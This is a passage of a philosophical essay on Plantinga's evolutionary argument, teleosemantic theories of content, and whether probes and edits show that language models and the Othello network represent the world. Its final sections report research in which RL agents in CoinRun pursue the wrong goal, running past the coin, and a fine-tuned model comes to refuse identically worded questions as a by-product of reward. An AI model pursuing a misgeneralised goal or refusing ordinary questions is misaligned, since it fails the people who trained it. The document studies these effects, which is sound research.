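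Stephen Law denies that they could be, in a paper reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*. He thinks that what a belief makes people do is conceptually linked to what it is likely to be about. To illustrate, he invents a content that a state has if it scores at least 30 points. A state gets 20 points for causing one kind of behaviour, 20 for causing a second kind, and 15 for having a property unrelated to behaviour, and it loses 12 for causing a third kind of behaviour. No single property is essential. But if the first two kinds of behaviour help an animal survive and the third harms it, selection will tend to favour states with this content.

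Law supposes that real contents work in a similar, more complicated way. A thirsty man walks five miles south and reaches the only water within range. The state that sent him south is much more likely to be the belief that water lies to the south than the belief that it lies to the north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. So if he survives, the belief that saved him was probably true. The argument doesn't depend on materialism, because it would also hold if beliefs were made of "soul-stuff".

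It also doesn't matter whether the content causes the walking. If states that send thirsty people south usually have the content *water to the south*, then selection for those states also produces true beliefs, even if semantic epiphenomenalism is true. In Plantinga's 2011 example, R has a probability of 0.2 if content is causally idle and 1 if it isn't. Law gives us a reason to dispute the 0.2. If we raise it to 0.9, P(R | N&E) is at least 0.9, however likely semantic epiphenomenalism is.

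Law assumes that the man wants water, but desires have content too. Perhaps he hates water, believes it is all in the north, and walks south to get away from it. His behaviour on one occasion can't rule this out. But when he reaches the lake and recognises it, he should turn back, and then he will die of thirst. To explain his survival, we have to suppose that he also mistakes the lake for something else. Cross mentions a related objection from Law, that strange contents, if assigned systematically, lead to harmful behaviour once we consider an open-ended range of future situations. So behaviour over a lifetime constrains beliefs and desires together much more than a single walk does.

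Boudry and Vlerick make a similar complaint about what they call arbitrary content labelling. Plantinga compares a belief's content to the fact that a ball is a birthday present, which is irrelevant to whether the ball breaks a window. Boudry and Vlerick instead compare it to the number a calculator key stands for. If someone swaps the printed labels on the 3 and 4 keys, the circuits work as before, but this doesn't show that the 3 key could have meant 4. It means 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the machine, and anyone who uses the calculator will soon notice that the label is wrong.

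They also think that Plantinga confuses what would happen if a belief had a different content with what would happen if it had the same content but were false. Suppose an early hominid believes that a mushroom is safe and eats it. The belief causes the same movements whether it is true or false, as Plantinga says, but if it is false the hominid may be poisoned. This is a good answer to his claim that a neural property would be just as adaptive if its content were false, provided that the belief is about the mushroom. If the belief were about arithmetic, its truth would have nothing to do with whether the mushroom was poisonous. The answer therefore needs a reason to think that beliefs are about the things they help us deal with. Law appeals to a widely shared intuition that they are, and teleosemantics is an attempt to explain why.

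### Looking for the consumer of naturalism

Plantinga takes Millikan's theory as the model for teleosemantics and grants that it might fit a belief about predators, where the belief's consumer is the system that makes the animal flee.

Plantinga then looks for a similar arrangement behind the belief that there is no God. The consumer would presumably be the whole person or some part of their mind, and it would need a response that selection had favoured. But people respond to naturalism with despair, relief or indifference, and some leave their church or write books against religion. None of these responses, he argues, spread because they helped our ancestors to have children. Even if there were such a response, its success wouldn't depend on there being no God. He concludes that if teleosemantics were true, nobody would believe naturalism.

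His second reason is that a representation must presumably carry information about the condition it represents. A neural state that represents predators, for example, should raise the probability that predators are present. But if naturalism is true, no neural state can make naturalism more probable than it already is.

Millikan (2012), in *Troubles with Plantinga's Reading of Millikan*, replied that Plantinga had severely misread her theory. The theory, as she had set it out long before, might avoid his conclusion because it doesn't require a separate evolved response for each belief. Millikan treats a new belief much like a bee dance at an angle no bee has used before, so the belief in naturalism would get its content from the concepts in it and from the general functions of the systems that combine beliefs and act on them.

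Such a belief can also have practical uses. Suppose a farmer in a drought has time either to pray for rain or to dig a ditch from the river. If she believes that nobody answers prayers, she will dig, and whether that is the better choice depends partly on whether anybody answers them. This example covers much less than naturalism as a whole, and nobody has worked out in detail how Millikan's account applies to the separate concepts in a belief. These gaps leave the account of theoretical beliefs unfinished, but they don't show that it rules out such beliefs.

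Information is less of a problem for Millikan than for Dretske because she denies that representations have the function of indicating. She holds that producers carry natural information when they work Normally, but it's hard to see why this would require each complex belief to covary with its own condition.

Feng (2011), in *Naturalized truth and Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, defends an improved version of teleosemantics meant to answer Plantinga's criticisms. This version implies that a belief is more likely to be adaptive if it is true, at least for simple beliefs about physical objects in human environments. Feng also argues that Plantinga begs the question, because only someone with an anti-materialist conception of content would think that a useful neural state could have any content at all. This seems a fair reply to someone who relies on imagining a tiger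 detector that means *it is raining*. A materialist with a theory of content can say that no such state is possible.

In his paper, Plantinga doesn't consider whether teleosemantics would make R probable, because he first rejects the theory as inadmissible. If he is wrong to reject it, the question is still open. Teleosemantics alone doesn't answer it, because a link between content and success doesn't by itself make beliefs likely to be true.

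### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose a predator is nearby 5% of the time. An animal has an internal alarm that goes off 99% of the time when there is a predator and 20% of the time when there isn't. On Millikan's view, as lecture notes from the University of Houston explain, the alarm's consumer is the wiring that connects it to the flight response. Fleeing helps only when there is danger, so the alarm means danger.

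Of 10,000 moments, 500 have a predator and 9,500 don't. The alarm goes off in 495 of the moments with a predator and 1,900 of those without, so only about 21% of alarms are true. Suppose that missing a predator lowers the animal's fitness by 100 units, fleeing for nothing lowers it by 1, and fleeing from a real predator doesn't lower it. Five misses and 1,900 needless flights then lower it by 2,400 units, or 0.24 per moment. We can compare this with a stricter alarm, which detects 80% of predators and goes off only 1% of the time when there are none, and with an animal that has no alarm and either always flees or never does.

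| Strategy | Alarms that are true | All verdicts that are correct | Cost per moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 21% | 81% | 0.24 |
| Strict alarm | 81% | 98% | 1.01 |
| Always flee | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Never flee | none given | 95% | 5.00 |

In the third column, silence counts as the verdict that there is no predator. The strict alarm is more accurate on both measures, yet it does the animal four times as much harm as the sensitive one, and slightly more than running away all the time would. With these hit and false-alarm rates, selection favours the sensitive alarm whenever a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a needless flight.

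So selection can favour the less accurate of two mechanisms, although both represent danger and content depends on success in the way teleosemantics requires. Plantinga calls a faculty reliable if the great bulk of its deliverances are true, so whether the sensitive alarm is reliable depends on whether silence counts as a deliverance. If it does, 81% of the alarm's deliverances are true, which is more than the three quarters he asks for in his calculations. If only alarms count, the faculty falls far short. Counting silence isn't obviously right either, since an animal that never notices any predator would then score 95%.

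Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, proposes a better measure, by which a reliable mechanism produces the belief that *p* in at least about 95% of the cases where *p* is true and in no more than about 5% of the cases where it is false. Neither alarm meets this standard, because the sensitive one gives too many false alarms and the strict one misses too many predators.

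Marques Segundo also uses these rates to criticise Plantinga's assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true. If a proposition has a probability of one half, both initially and given that the creature believes it, then the creature must be just as likely to believe it when it is false as when it is true. The belief would then carry no information about whether the proposition is true, so Plantinga would be assuming the unreliability he wanted to prove. This slightly misreads Plantinga, who gives each belief an even chance because he thinks we can't tell what its content is, not because he assumes that it fails to track anything. But if we can use teleosemantics to work out the content, he can no longer assume an even chance.

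In the example, an alarm that went off at random could never do better than always fleeing, which has a loss of 0.95. The sensitive alarm is worth having only because it responds to predators, and when it goes off, the chance that one is nearby rises from 5% to 21%. So selection can favor using a signal only if the signal tracks the condition it represents better than chance. Teleosemantics therefore provides enough to refute the claim that truth and usefulness are unrelated, but much less than R.

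A further premise might close the gap, such as that human beliefs, unlike alarms, serve many purposes. An alarm that controls only flight can lean heavily towards caution, but a person may use the belief that a leopard is nearby to decide whether to run, where to graze the goats and whether to set a trap. A bias that helps with the first decision can make the others worse. If the chance of a leopard is one in five, it would be better to believe that and weigh the consequences of being wrong separately for each decision. Boudry and Vlerick accept that some false beliefs can arise because one kind of error does more harm than another, but they say that false beliefs that are useful in themselves have proved hard to find. They quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

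### Simulated perception

The alarm is a very small example of what biologists call an optimality model, in which one lists the available strategies and works out which is fittest. Marques Segundo complains that Plantinga never offers such a model, only a story in which false beliefs happen to be useful. A proper model would have to include how much creatures vary in reliability and what they give up to get things right.

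Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, has built models of perception that support a conclusion close to Plantinga's, that "fitness beats truth". In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, artificial animals competed for territories containing different amounts of a resource. Some animals perceived the amounts, while others perceived only a few categories that reflected how much a territory would benefit them. When a middling amount was best, the second kind could drive the first to extinction. Hoffman and other colleagues later proved that an animal that maximises its expected payoff does at least as well as one that estimates the most probable state of the world and acts on that estimate.

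For example, suppose water holes come in eight equally common depths. The benefits of drinking from them, from shallowest to deepest, are 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1. An animal has to choose between two holes of random depth, and its eyes can sort them into only two categories. If the categories are *shallow* (depths 1 to 4) and *deep* (5 to 8), each has an average benefit of 4, so telling them apart doesn't help the animal choose. If they are *good* (3 to 6) and *bad* (the rest), the averages are 6 and 2. At least one of the two holes is good three quarters of the time, so the animal can expect a benefit of ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5.

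Animals that see *good* and *bad* will outcompete the others, but it isn't clear that they see anything falsely. On a teleosemantic theory, *good* represents either that the hole is between depths 3 and 6 or that it is good to drink from, and both are true whenever the animal's eyes work properly. Plantinga needs a reason to think that most of what evolved perception represents is false, but Hoffman's results are only a reason to doubt that it matches the structure of the world.

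Even the first conclusion depends on perception having a single purpose. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues published simulations in which one perceptual system had to serve several independent goals and couldn't adjust its output to the current goal. As they added goals, the difference between perceiving payoffs and perceiving the world accurately disappeared. The water holes show how this could happen. Suppose the animal also sometimes wants to wade across, which is safe only at depths 1 to 4. To serve both goals, its eyes must distinguish holes that are good for wading only (depths 1 and 2), for both (3 and 4), for drinking only (5 and 6) and for neither (7 and 8). These four categories are a rough measure of depth.

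Martínez had raised a related objection in 2019, arguing that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that act on single cues. Often an animal can tell what is useful only by combining several pieces of information. The value of a water hole, for example, may depend on its depth and on how thirsty the animal is. The eyes can't detect thirst, so it is better for them to register depth and for another system to combine this with information from the body. In such cases, Martínez argues, an animal that maximises usefulness must first represent how things objectively are.

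Both replies identify conditions under which accurate perception is an advantage, and human beings seem to meet them unusually well, since we have many goals and keep finding new uses for what we know. Neither reply shows that accuracy is always best, and an animal with one goal and few resources may do best with something like the alarm. The models' designers decide what each state is about when they set the models up, so the models can't be used to determine it. They help answer Plantinga's argument only in combination with a theory of content.

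### From leopards to metaphysics

All this supports beliefs about leopards and water better than it supports belief in naturalism. Boudry and Vlerick reply that scientific beliefs don't depend on our unaided minds. Scientists correct one another over generations, use mathematics to track long calculations, and build instruments that detect what the senses can't. For example, people seem inclined to think species have fixed essences, and biologists had to overcome this to accept Darwin's theory of natural selection. In their view, Plantinga commits a "foundationalist fallacy" when he assumes that shaky foundations must bring down everything built on them. If our faculties start out somewhat reliable, we can check evidence from one source against another and gradually become more confident in both.

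Checking of this kind can't start if our faculties are no better than chance, so a naturalist still needs a link between content and success like those Law, Millikan and Feng propose. Given such a link, Boudry and Vlerick have a good case for trusting E. Their case for N is weaker, because fossils and genes are evidence that species evolved, not that there is no God. Naturalists need separate arguments for N, and the success of ordinary beliefs only indirectly supports the reasoning in those arguments.

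It's also unclear whether a naturalist must finish a theory of content before using it in this way. Cross thinks the dispute over Plantinga's argument will last as long as philosophers disagree about how much unfinished theories should shape our beliefs. People had good reason to think that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how, because they had tried it on people in pain. But Plantinga would say that naturalists can't test their own minds in the same way.

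## Reading a trained network by the information it carries

Machine learning researchers who call any information-carrying state a representation are in practice using something close to an indicator theory. They have run into many of the same problems as the philosophers who defended such theories.

### How a probe works

The standard tool is the linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* to find out whether language models encode the truth of statements.

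1. *Collect activations.* They gave a model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." At each of its 32 layers they recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model can draw on every earlier word. Each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. *Label the inputs.* Each statement gets a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is false.
3. *Fit a classifier.* The probe calculates the probability that a statement is true as σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the list of activations, μ is the average list for the training statements, w is a list of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the probe means adjusting w until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible.
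4. *Test it on statements left out of the fitting.*

In a network with two units, h − μ might be (2, −1) and w might be (1.5, 0.5). Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) gives a probability of about 0.92, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probability.

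The fourth step is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand statements, even a random one. Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and outside properties grows as models get larger. But if the probe also does well on new statements, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents truth.

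### What a good score leaves open

A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't carry more information about anything than the input does. But they may carry nearly all of it, and then a probe can succeed just because the answer was easy to work out from the input.

A network can also carry information that its answers don't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six freely downloadable base models, and fine-tuned versions of them, on German texts written by people or by AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well. But when Laubrock asked the models which texts an AI had written, their answers did not separate the two kinds, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. The models may use the information for something else, such as continuing a text in the same style. Simple counts of word sequences also separated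 the texts, so the probes may have detected only surface features.

Even when a network uses what a probe finds, the probe's label may misdescribe it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that a model that has learned to tell verbs from nouns may look much like one that has learned to tell processes from things. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from the visual cortex, where some cells respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a small element of a texture, so a probe trained on any of these labels could succeed.

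### Controls and edits

One remedy is to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The network can't have encoded these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. A score of 97% on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network if the probe also scores 93% on random labels, and better evidence if it scores only 70% on them.

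Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a different remedy: compare each probe with a "floor", which is how well one can predict the property from simple features of the input, and a "ceiling", which is how well one could predict it from the whole input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to a well-known finding that Llama 2, a family of language models, encodes the coordinates of places. The spelling of a place's name alone accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 46% within the United States. The published probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the remaining variation, so the finding still holds. A similar finding about places in New York City does not hold, because spelling accounted for 33% of the variation there, while the published probes accounted for 22% in a small model and 36%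 in a large one, which is within the margin of error of the figure for spelling alone.

Neither remedy can establish that the network uses the information, so researchers have to intervene on the activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with grammatical number. A model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is". When researchers erased the information about number from a model's activations, its verbs agreed with their subjects less often. Many kinds of damage might make a model's grammar worse, so changing the information gives stronger evidence than erasing it. If an edit from plural to singular makes "is" more likely than "are", the behaviour has changed just as the proposed content predicts.

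### The Othello experiments

The standard example of combining probes with edits is a 2022 study that used the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but finding out who owns them requires working through all the captures.

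Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

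They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Li and colleagues had some evidence against this, because the same kind of probe misclassified about 25% of squares on an untrained network. But an untrained network may also scramble the moves, making them harder to read.

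Their stronger evidence came from edits. They picked a square and nudged the activations until the probe reported a different colour there, using the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activations, L measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the nudge. They did this at several layers in turn, because later layers would otherwise recover the old board from activations they hadn't edited. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted every illegal move it included and every legal move it left out. The predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly. This was true even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have met in training.

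In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network codes discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then +1 means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn. A linear probe for black has to give that number a fixed weight, so it will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. The linear probe for black and white was right 75% of the time at best. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 74% of the time, since about 47% of squares are empty on average. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe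 was right 99.6% of the time.

This also made the edits much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had captured, and could partly undo a capture by subtracting it. The first two rows of the table are from Li and colleagues, and the rest are from Nanda and colleagues.

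| Edit | Average errors if the network ignored the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a capture by subtracting a direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

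These results are hard to explain unless the network uses something that corresponds to the board, though it may use other information too. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so there may be shortcuts. But edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts.

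Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding, though it has complicated the rest. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure that many studies support, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. It also reports that linear board representations appear even in a network with a single layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the approach to variants of the game, with a separate linear classifier for each of the 64 squares. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) cite evidence from 2024 that the network predicts moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. This makes the second step look less intelligent, but the network is still using its representation of the board.

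Garg's reanalysis compares the linear probes with a baseline classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores captures. This baseline gets the colours right 80% of the time. A linear probe for black and white scores 74%, so it recovers (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −30%, of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The original linear probes therefore provided no evidence that the network tracks captures, and little evidence that it represents the board. The relabelled probe, for "mine" and "yours", scores 99% against a baseline of 81% and recovers 92% of the gap, which is a great deal of evidence that the network represents the board.

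### Do language models keep track of truth?

The Othello network was small, and researchers could reconstruct its board exactly. They have also probed language models for whether a statement is true, with less clear results. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that could separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. A probe might, for example, have detected whether a city and a country go together, in which case it would classify "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly.

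Poulis and colleagues found something like this, but only at some depths. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly reversed. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they separated true from false but reversed the two. In the middle layers, one direction worked for both kinds of sentence. So probes trained on the same labels at different layers of one model can pick up different properties, and only the later ones are plausibly about truth.

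How well probes can read truth also depends on the kind of statement. Truth became readable only in later layers for sums and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts also generalised much worse to statements that took a few steps to check. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests models of up to 70 billion parameters, argues that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. It counts a probe as successful on negated statements if the probe scores above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold.

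Surface features explain some of the published successes. Garg found that simple counts of letters and words could identify true statements of the form "x is larger than y", with the numbers written as words, 97% to 99% of the time. But those counts were useless for judging Spanish translations (49%), while published probes trained on the number statements reached 97% on the translations. The two sets seem unlikely to share wording that could explain this, so the result is some of the best evidence that a model has a general direction for truth, at least for simple statements.

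The newest results concern whether models use the information they carry. Laubrock found that probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, but several of the base models gave answers that didn't reflect it. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, fixed this. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions of a model. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the positions after the statement transferred the fix. In earlier layers the encoding of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined this way. Under a theory that requires use, the base models whose answers didn't reflect the information would not count as representing truth for the purpose of answering, even though they carried information about it.

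### Five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, of which they discuss five. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent, and a process of selection must have produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as such a process.

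For the first two conditions, they rely largely on probes and edits like those in the Othello experiments. They also cite work tracing chains of internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When it wrote verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. For reasoning, their examples include a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where the total wraps round after a fixed number. It first memorised sums and later developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For structure, they cite tests in which GPT-3, trained only on text, saw examples linking shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then name shades of blue from their codes.

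Goldstein and Levinstein also list contrary evidence. Models have done badly on tests of whether they had learned a coherent map of a city, and some that had learned "A is B" could not answer questions about "B is A". GPT-4o failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. Some of these models are now well out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representations in such cases may be present but very sensitive to context. They also accept that some of their conditions come in degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

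Their case for the first two conditions is strong. Their case that any one state meets all five is weaker, because the evidence comes from different networks. The edits to the board were made in a network trained only on Othello, the circular arithmetic comes from one trained on sums, and the colour tests examined GPT-3's answers but not its activations. Someone who thinks a representation must meet several conditions at once could accept all these results and still ask for an example of a state that does.

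### Information, use and error

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed more demanding criteria that apply to one pattern of activations at a time. The pattern must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first criterion and edits test the second. Millière and Buckner describe a way to look for the third.

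Suppose a model is given "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly continues with "are". A probe for the subject's number reads "plural" from the model's activations. Researchers then change only this information to "singular", and the model now prefers "is". This suggests that the model had misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the mistake. If the probe had read "singular" all along, the fault would lie in how the model used the information. Researchers could run the same test on the Othello network's rare illegal moves by checking whether its internal representation of the board was wrong and whether correcting that representation corrected the move.

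This kind of evidence can exclude many rival descriptions, such as that the state represents the number of the most recent noun. On that description, the state was accurate, since "cabinets" is plural, and the model's error was to choose its verb on that basis. But if the state reads "plural" after "The keys to the cabinet", as it must for the model to get such sentences right, it can't be tracking the most recent noun. Here, looking at both the information the state carries and how the model uses it rules out rival descriptions better than a bare correlation does, and also explains how the model handles new sentences.

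Probing and editing can't exclude a description made to fit the mistakes. The state might mean *the subject is plural, or it is singular and followed by a plural noun in a phrase like "the key to the cabinets"*. It would then be accurate for that phrase and for every other sentence where the model makes this mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. More precise measurements won't solve it, because this description and the *plural subject* description fit the same activations, probe scores, editing effects and anything else we could measure inside the network.

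We prefer the first description partly because the researchers labelled the training sentences by the subject's number, so any departure from those labels counts as an error. But the labels were chosen to train the probe, and another researcher could have chosen different ones. Millière and Buckner conclude that probes and edits can't by themselves distinguish a representation, which can be wrong, from a mere link in a causal chain. They think the standard for error has to come from what the state is supposed to do, which they look for mainly in the history of learning that shaped it.

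## Whether training gives a network's states functions

If the standard for error has to come from a network's learning history, teleosemantic theories can supply that standard only if training gives the network's states functions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories usually say that functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process". Some kinds of learning may not be similar enough. *Learning and selection* concludes that only some learning processes fit a general account of selection.

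### What training keeps, and why

In reinforcement learning, unlike in training by prediction, a network tries out actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers.

| Process | What varies | What lasts | Do the rejected alternatives ever exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits in a population | Traits whose bearers leave more descendants | Yes |
| An animal learning from rewards | The movements it tries | Connections behind rewarded movements | Yes, one after another |
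| Reinforcement learning in a network | The actions it tries | Changes that make rewarded actions more likely | Yes, one after another |
| Learning to predict labels or text | The parameters, from one step to the next | Changes that lower the loss | Mostly no |

Goldstein and Levinstein count training as selection because weights that reduce prediction error tend to last, as traits that raise fitness do. They accept that training, unlike random mutation, moves the weights towards a lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters. That seems right, because a selected-effects function requires only that a thing's past effects explain why it is there. Many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss then fades towards zero, so one that stays large does so because shrinking it would raise the loss.

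The most serious objection is that training involves no population. Natural selection favours some organisms over others that actually lived. Gradient descent usually works on one network, calculating what a small change would do and then making it. This is a problem for Garson's theory, on which a trait has a function only if it did better than others in the same population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds the variation in the random starting weights, because training strengthens some of them and weakens others. The population would then consist of connections within a single network, like those that compete in Garson's account of the brain.

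Reinforcement learning fits the idea of selection better, because the alternatives actually occur. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways, each about half the time. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob", it did the reverse. They then trained it only on A questions, rewarding each correct answer. By the end, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

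They also analysed an idealised mixture of policies, which are ways of choosing what to do. In this model, training changes the score that determines a policy's share of the mixture at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where wᵢ is the policy's current share, rᵢ is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. A policy gains if it earns more than average, much as a trait spreads if its bearers are fitter than average. Barzdukas and colleagues built the variants into their model deliberately, so we can't assume that ordinary networks contain anything so tidy.

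The experiment also produced a clear by-product. Alice's refusals never earned a reward, and became more common only because they came with correct answers to A questions. On a selected-effects theory, refusing B questions therefore has no function, although answering A questions does. Other features of a network may survive from its random starting weights because they did too little harm for training to remove them. So a successful probe isn't evidence of a function unless we also have reason to think the information it detects helped lower the loss during training.

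A network might instead get its functions from its designers, as a fuel gauge does. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces a language model's purposes from gradient descent to the people who designed it, and from them to evolution. But an engineer who chooses a loss doesn't choose the internal states that lower it, and usually doesn't know what they are. Similarly, if breeders select greyhounds for speed and the dogs' hearts grow larger, the larger hearts have the function of pumping more blood, even if no breeder thought about hearts.

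Training retains weights, but the states that might represent something are activations, and a new input may produce a pattern of activations that has never occurred before. On Millikan's theory, such a pattern can have a function derived from the mechanism that produced it, as a bee dance at a new angle does. Garson considers derived functions a cumbersome addition to the theory of function, while Roloff defends them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. It's hard to see how a theory of content for networks could do without them or something similar, such as Neander's response functions.

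### Two cues for one target

Even if training confers functions, it may not settle what a state represents. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Two cues are always present when a certain target is, and never otherwise. The output should be 1 when the target is present. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent on half the squared error, ½(1 − y)², changes each of them by

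Δwᵢ = η(1 − y)xᵢ,

where η is the step size. Both weights grow in proportion to their inputs until the output reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, the weights end at 0.5 and 0.5. If the second cue is twice as strong, with inputs of 1 and 2, and η is 0.1, training goes as follows.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
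| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The second cue now contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the output, although both cues predict the target equally well. If the cues later stop occurring together, the second alone produces an output of 0.8 and the first alone only 0.2.

The final weights also depend on the starting weights. If w₁ starts at 0.5 instead of zero, the weights end at 0.6 and 0.2, and the first cue supplies 60% of the output. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used almost the same rule in 1972 to model conditioning in animals, which learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the outcome.

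On an indicator theory, the output could equally represent either cue or the target, because a high output during training guaranteed that all three were present. A consumer-based theory favours the target, since acting on the output would have succeeded when the target was there. On Neander's theory, the output represents the target if the target causes the cues, because the network then responds to the target by responding to them. If the target merely accompanies the cues, the network has never responded to it, and the output can represent only the cues. The 80% measures how much each cue contributes to the output, and either cue could have been sufficient without the other, so the figure doesn't help to choose between these answers.

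### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. But an agent that heads for the right-hand end also gets the coin, so it earns the same reward whichever of the two it aims for.

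Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained agents with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always beside the wall at the end of the level. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

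In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was visible behind it. They also developed a method that produced two candidate goals for a person to choose between. With that single choice and some further training, an agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

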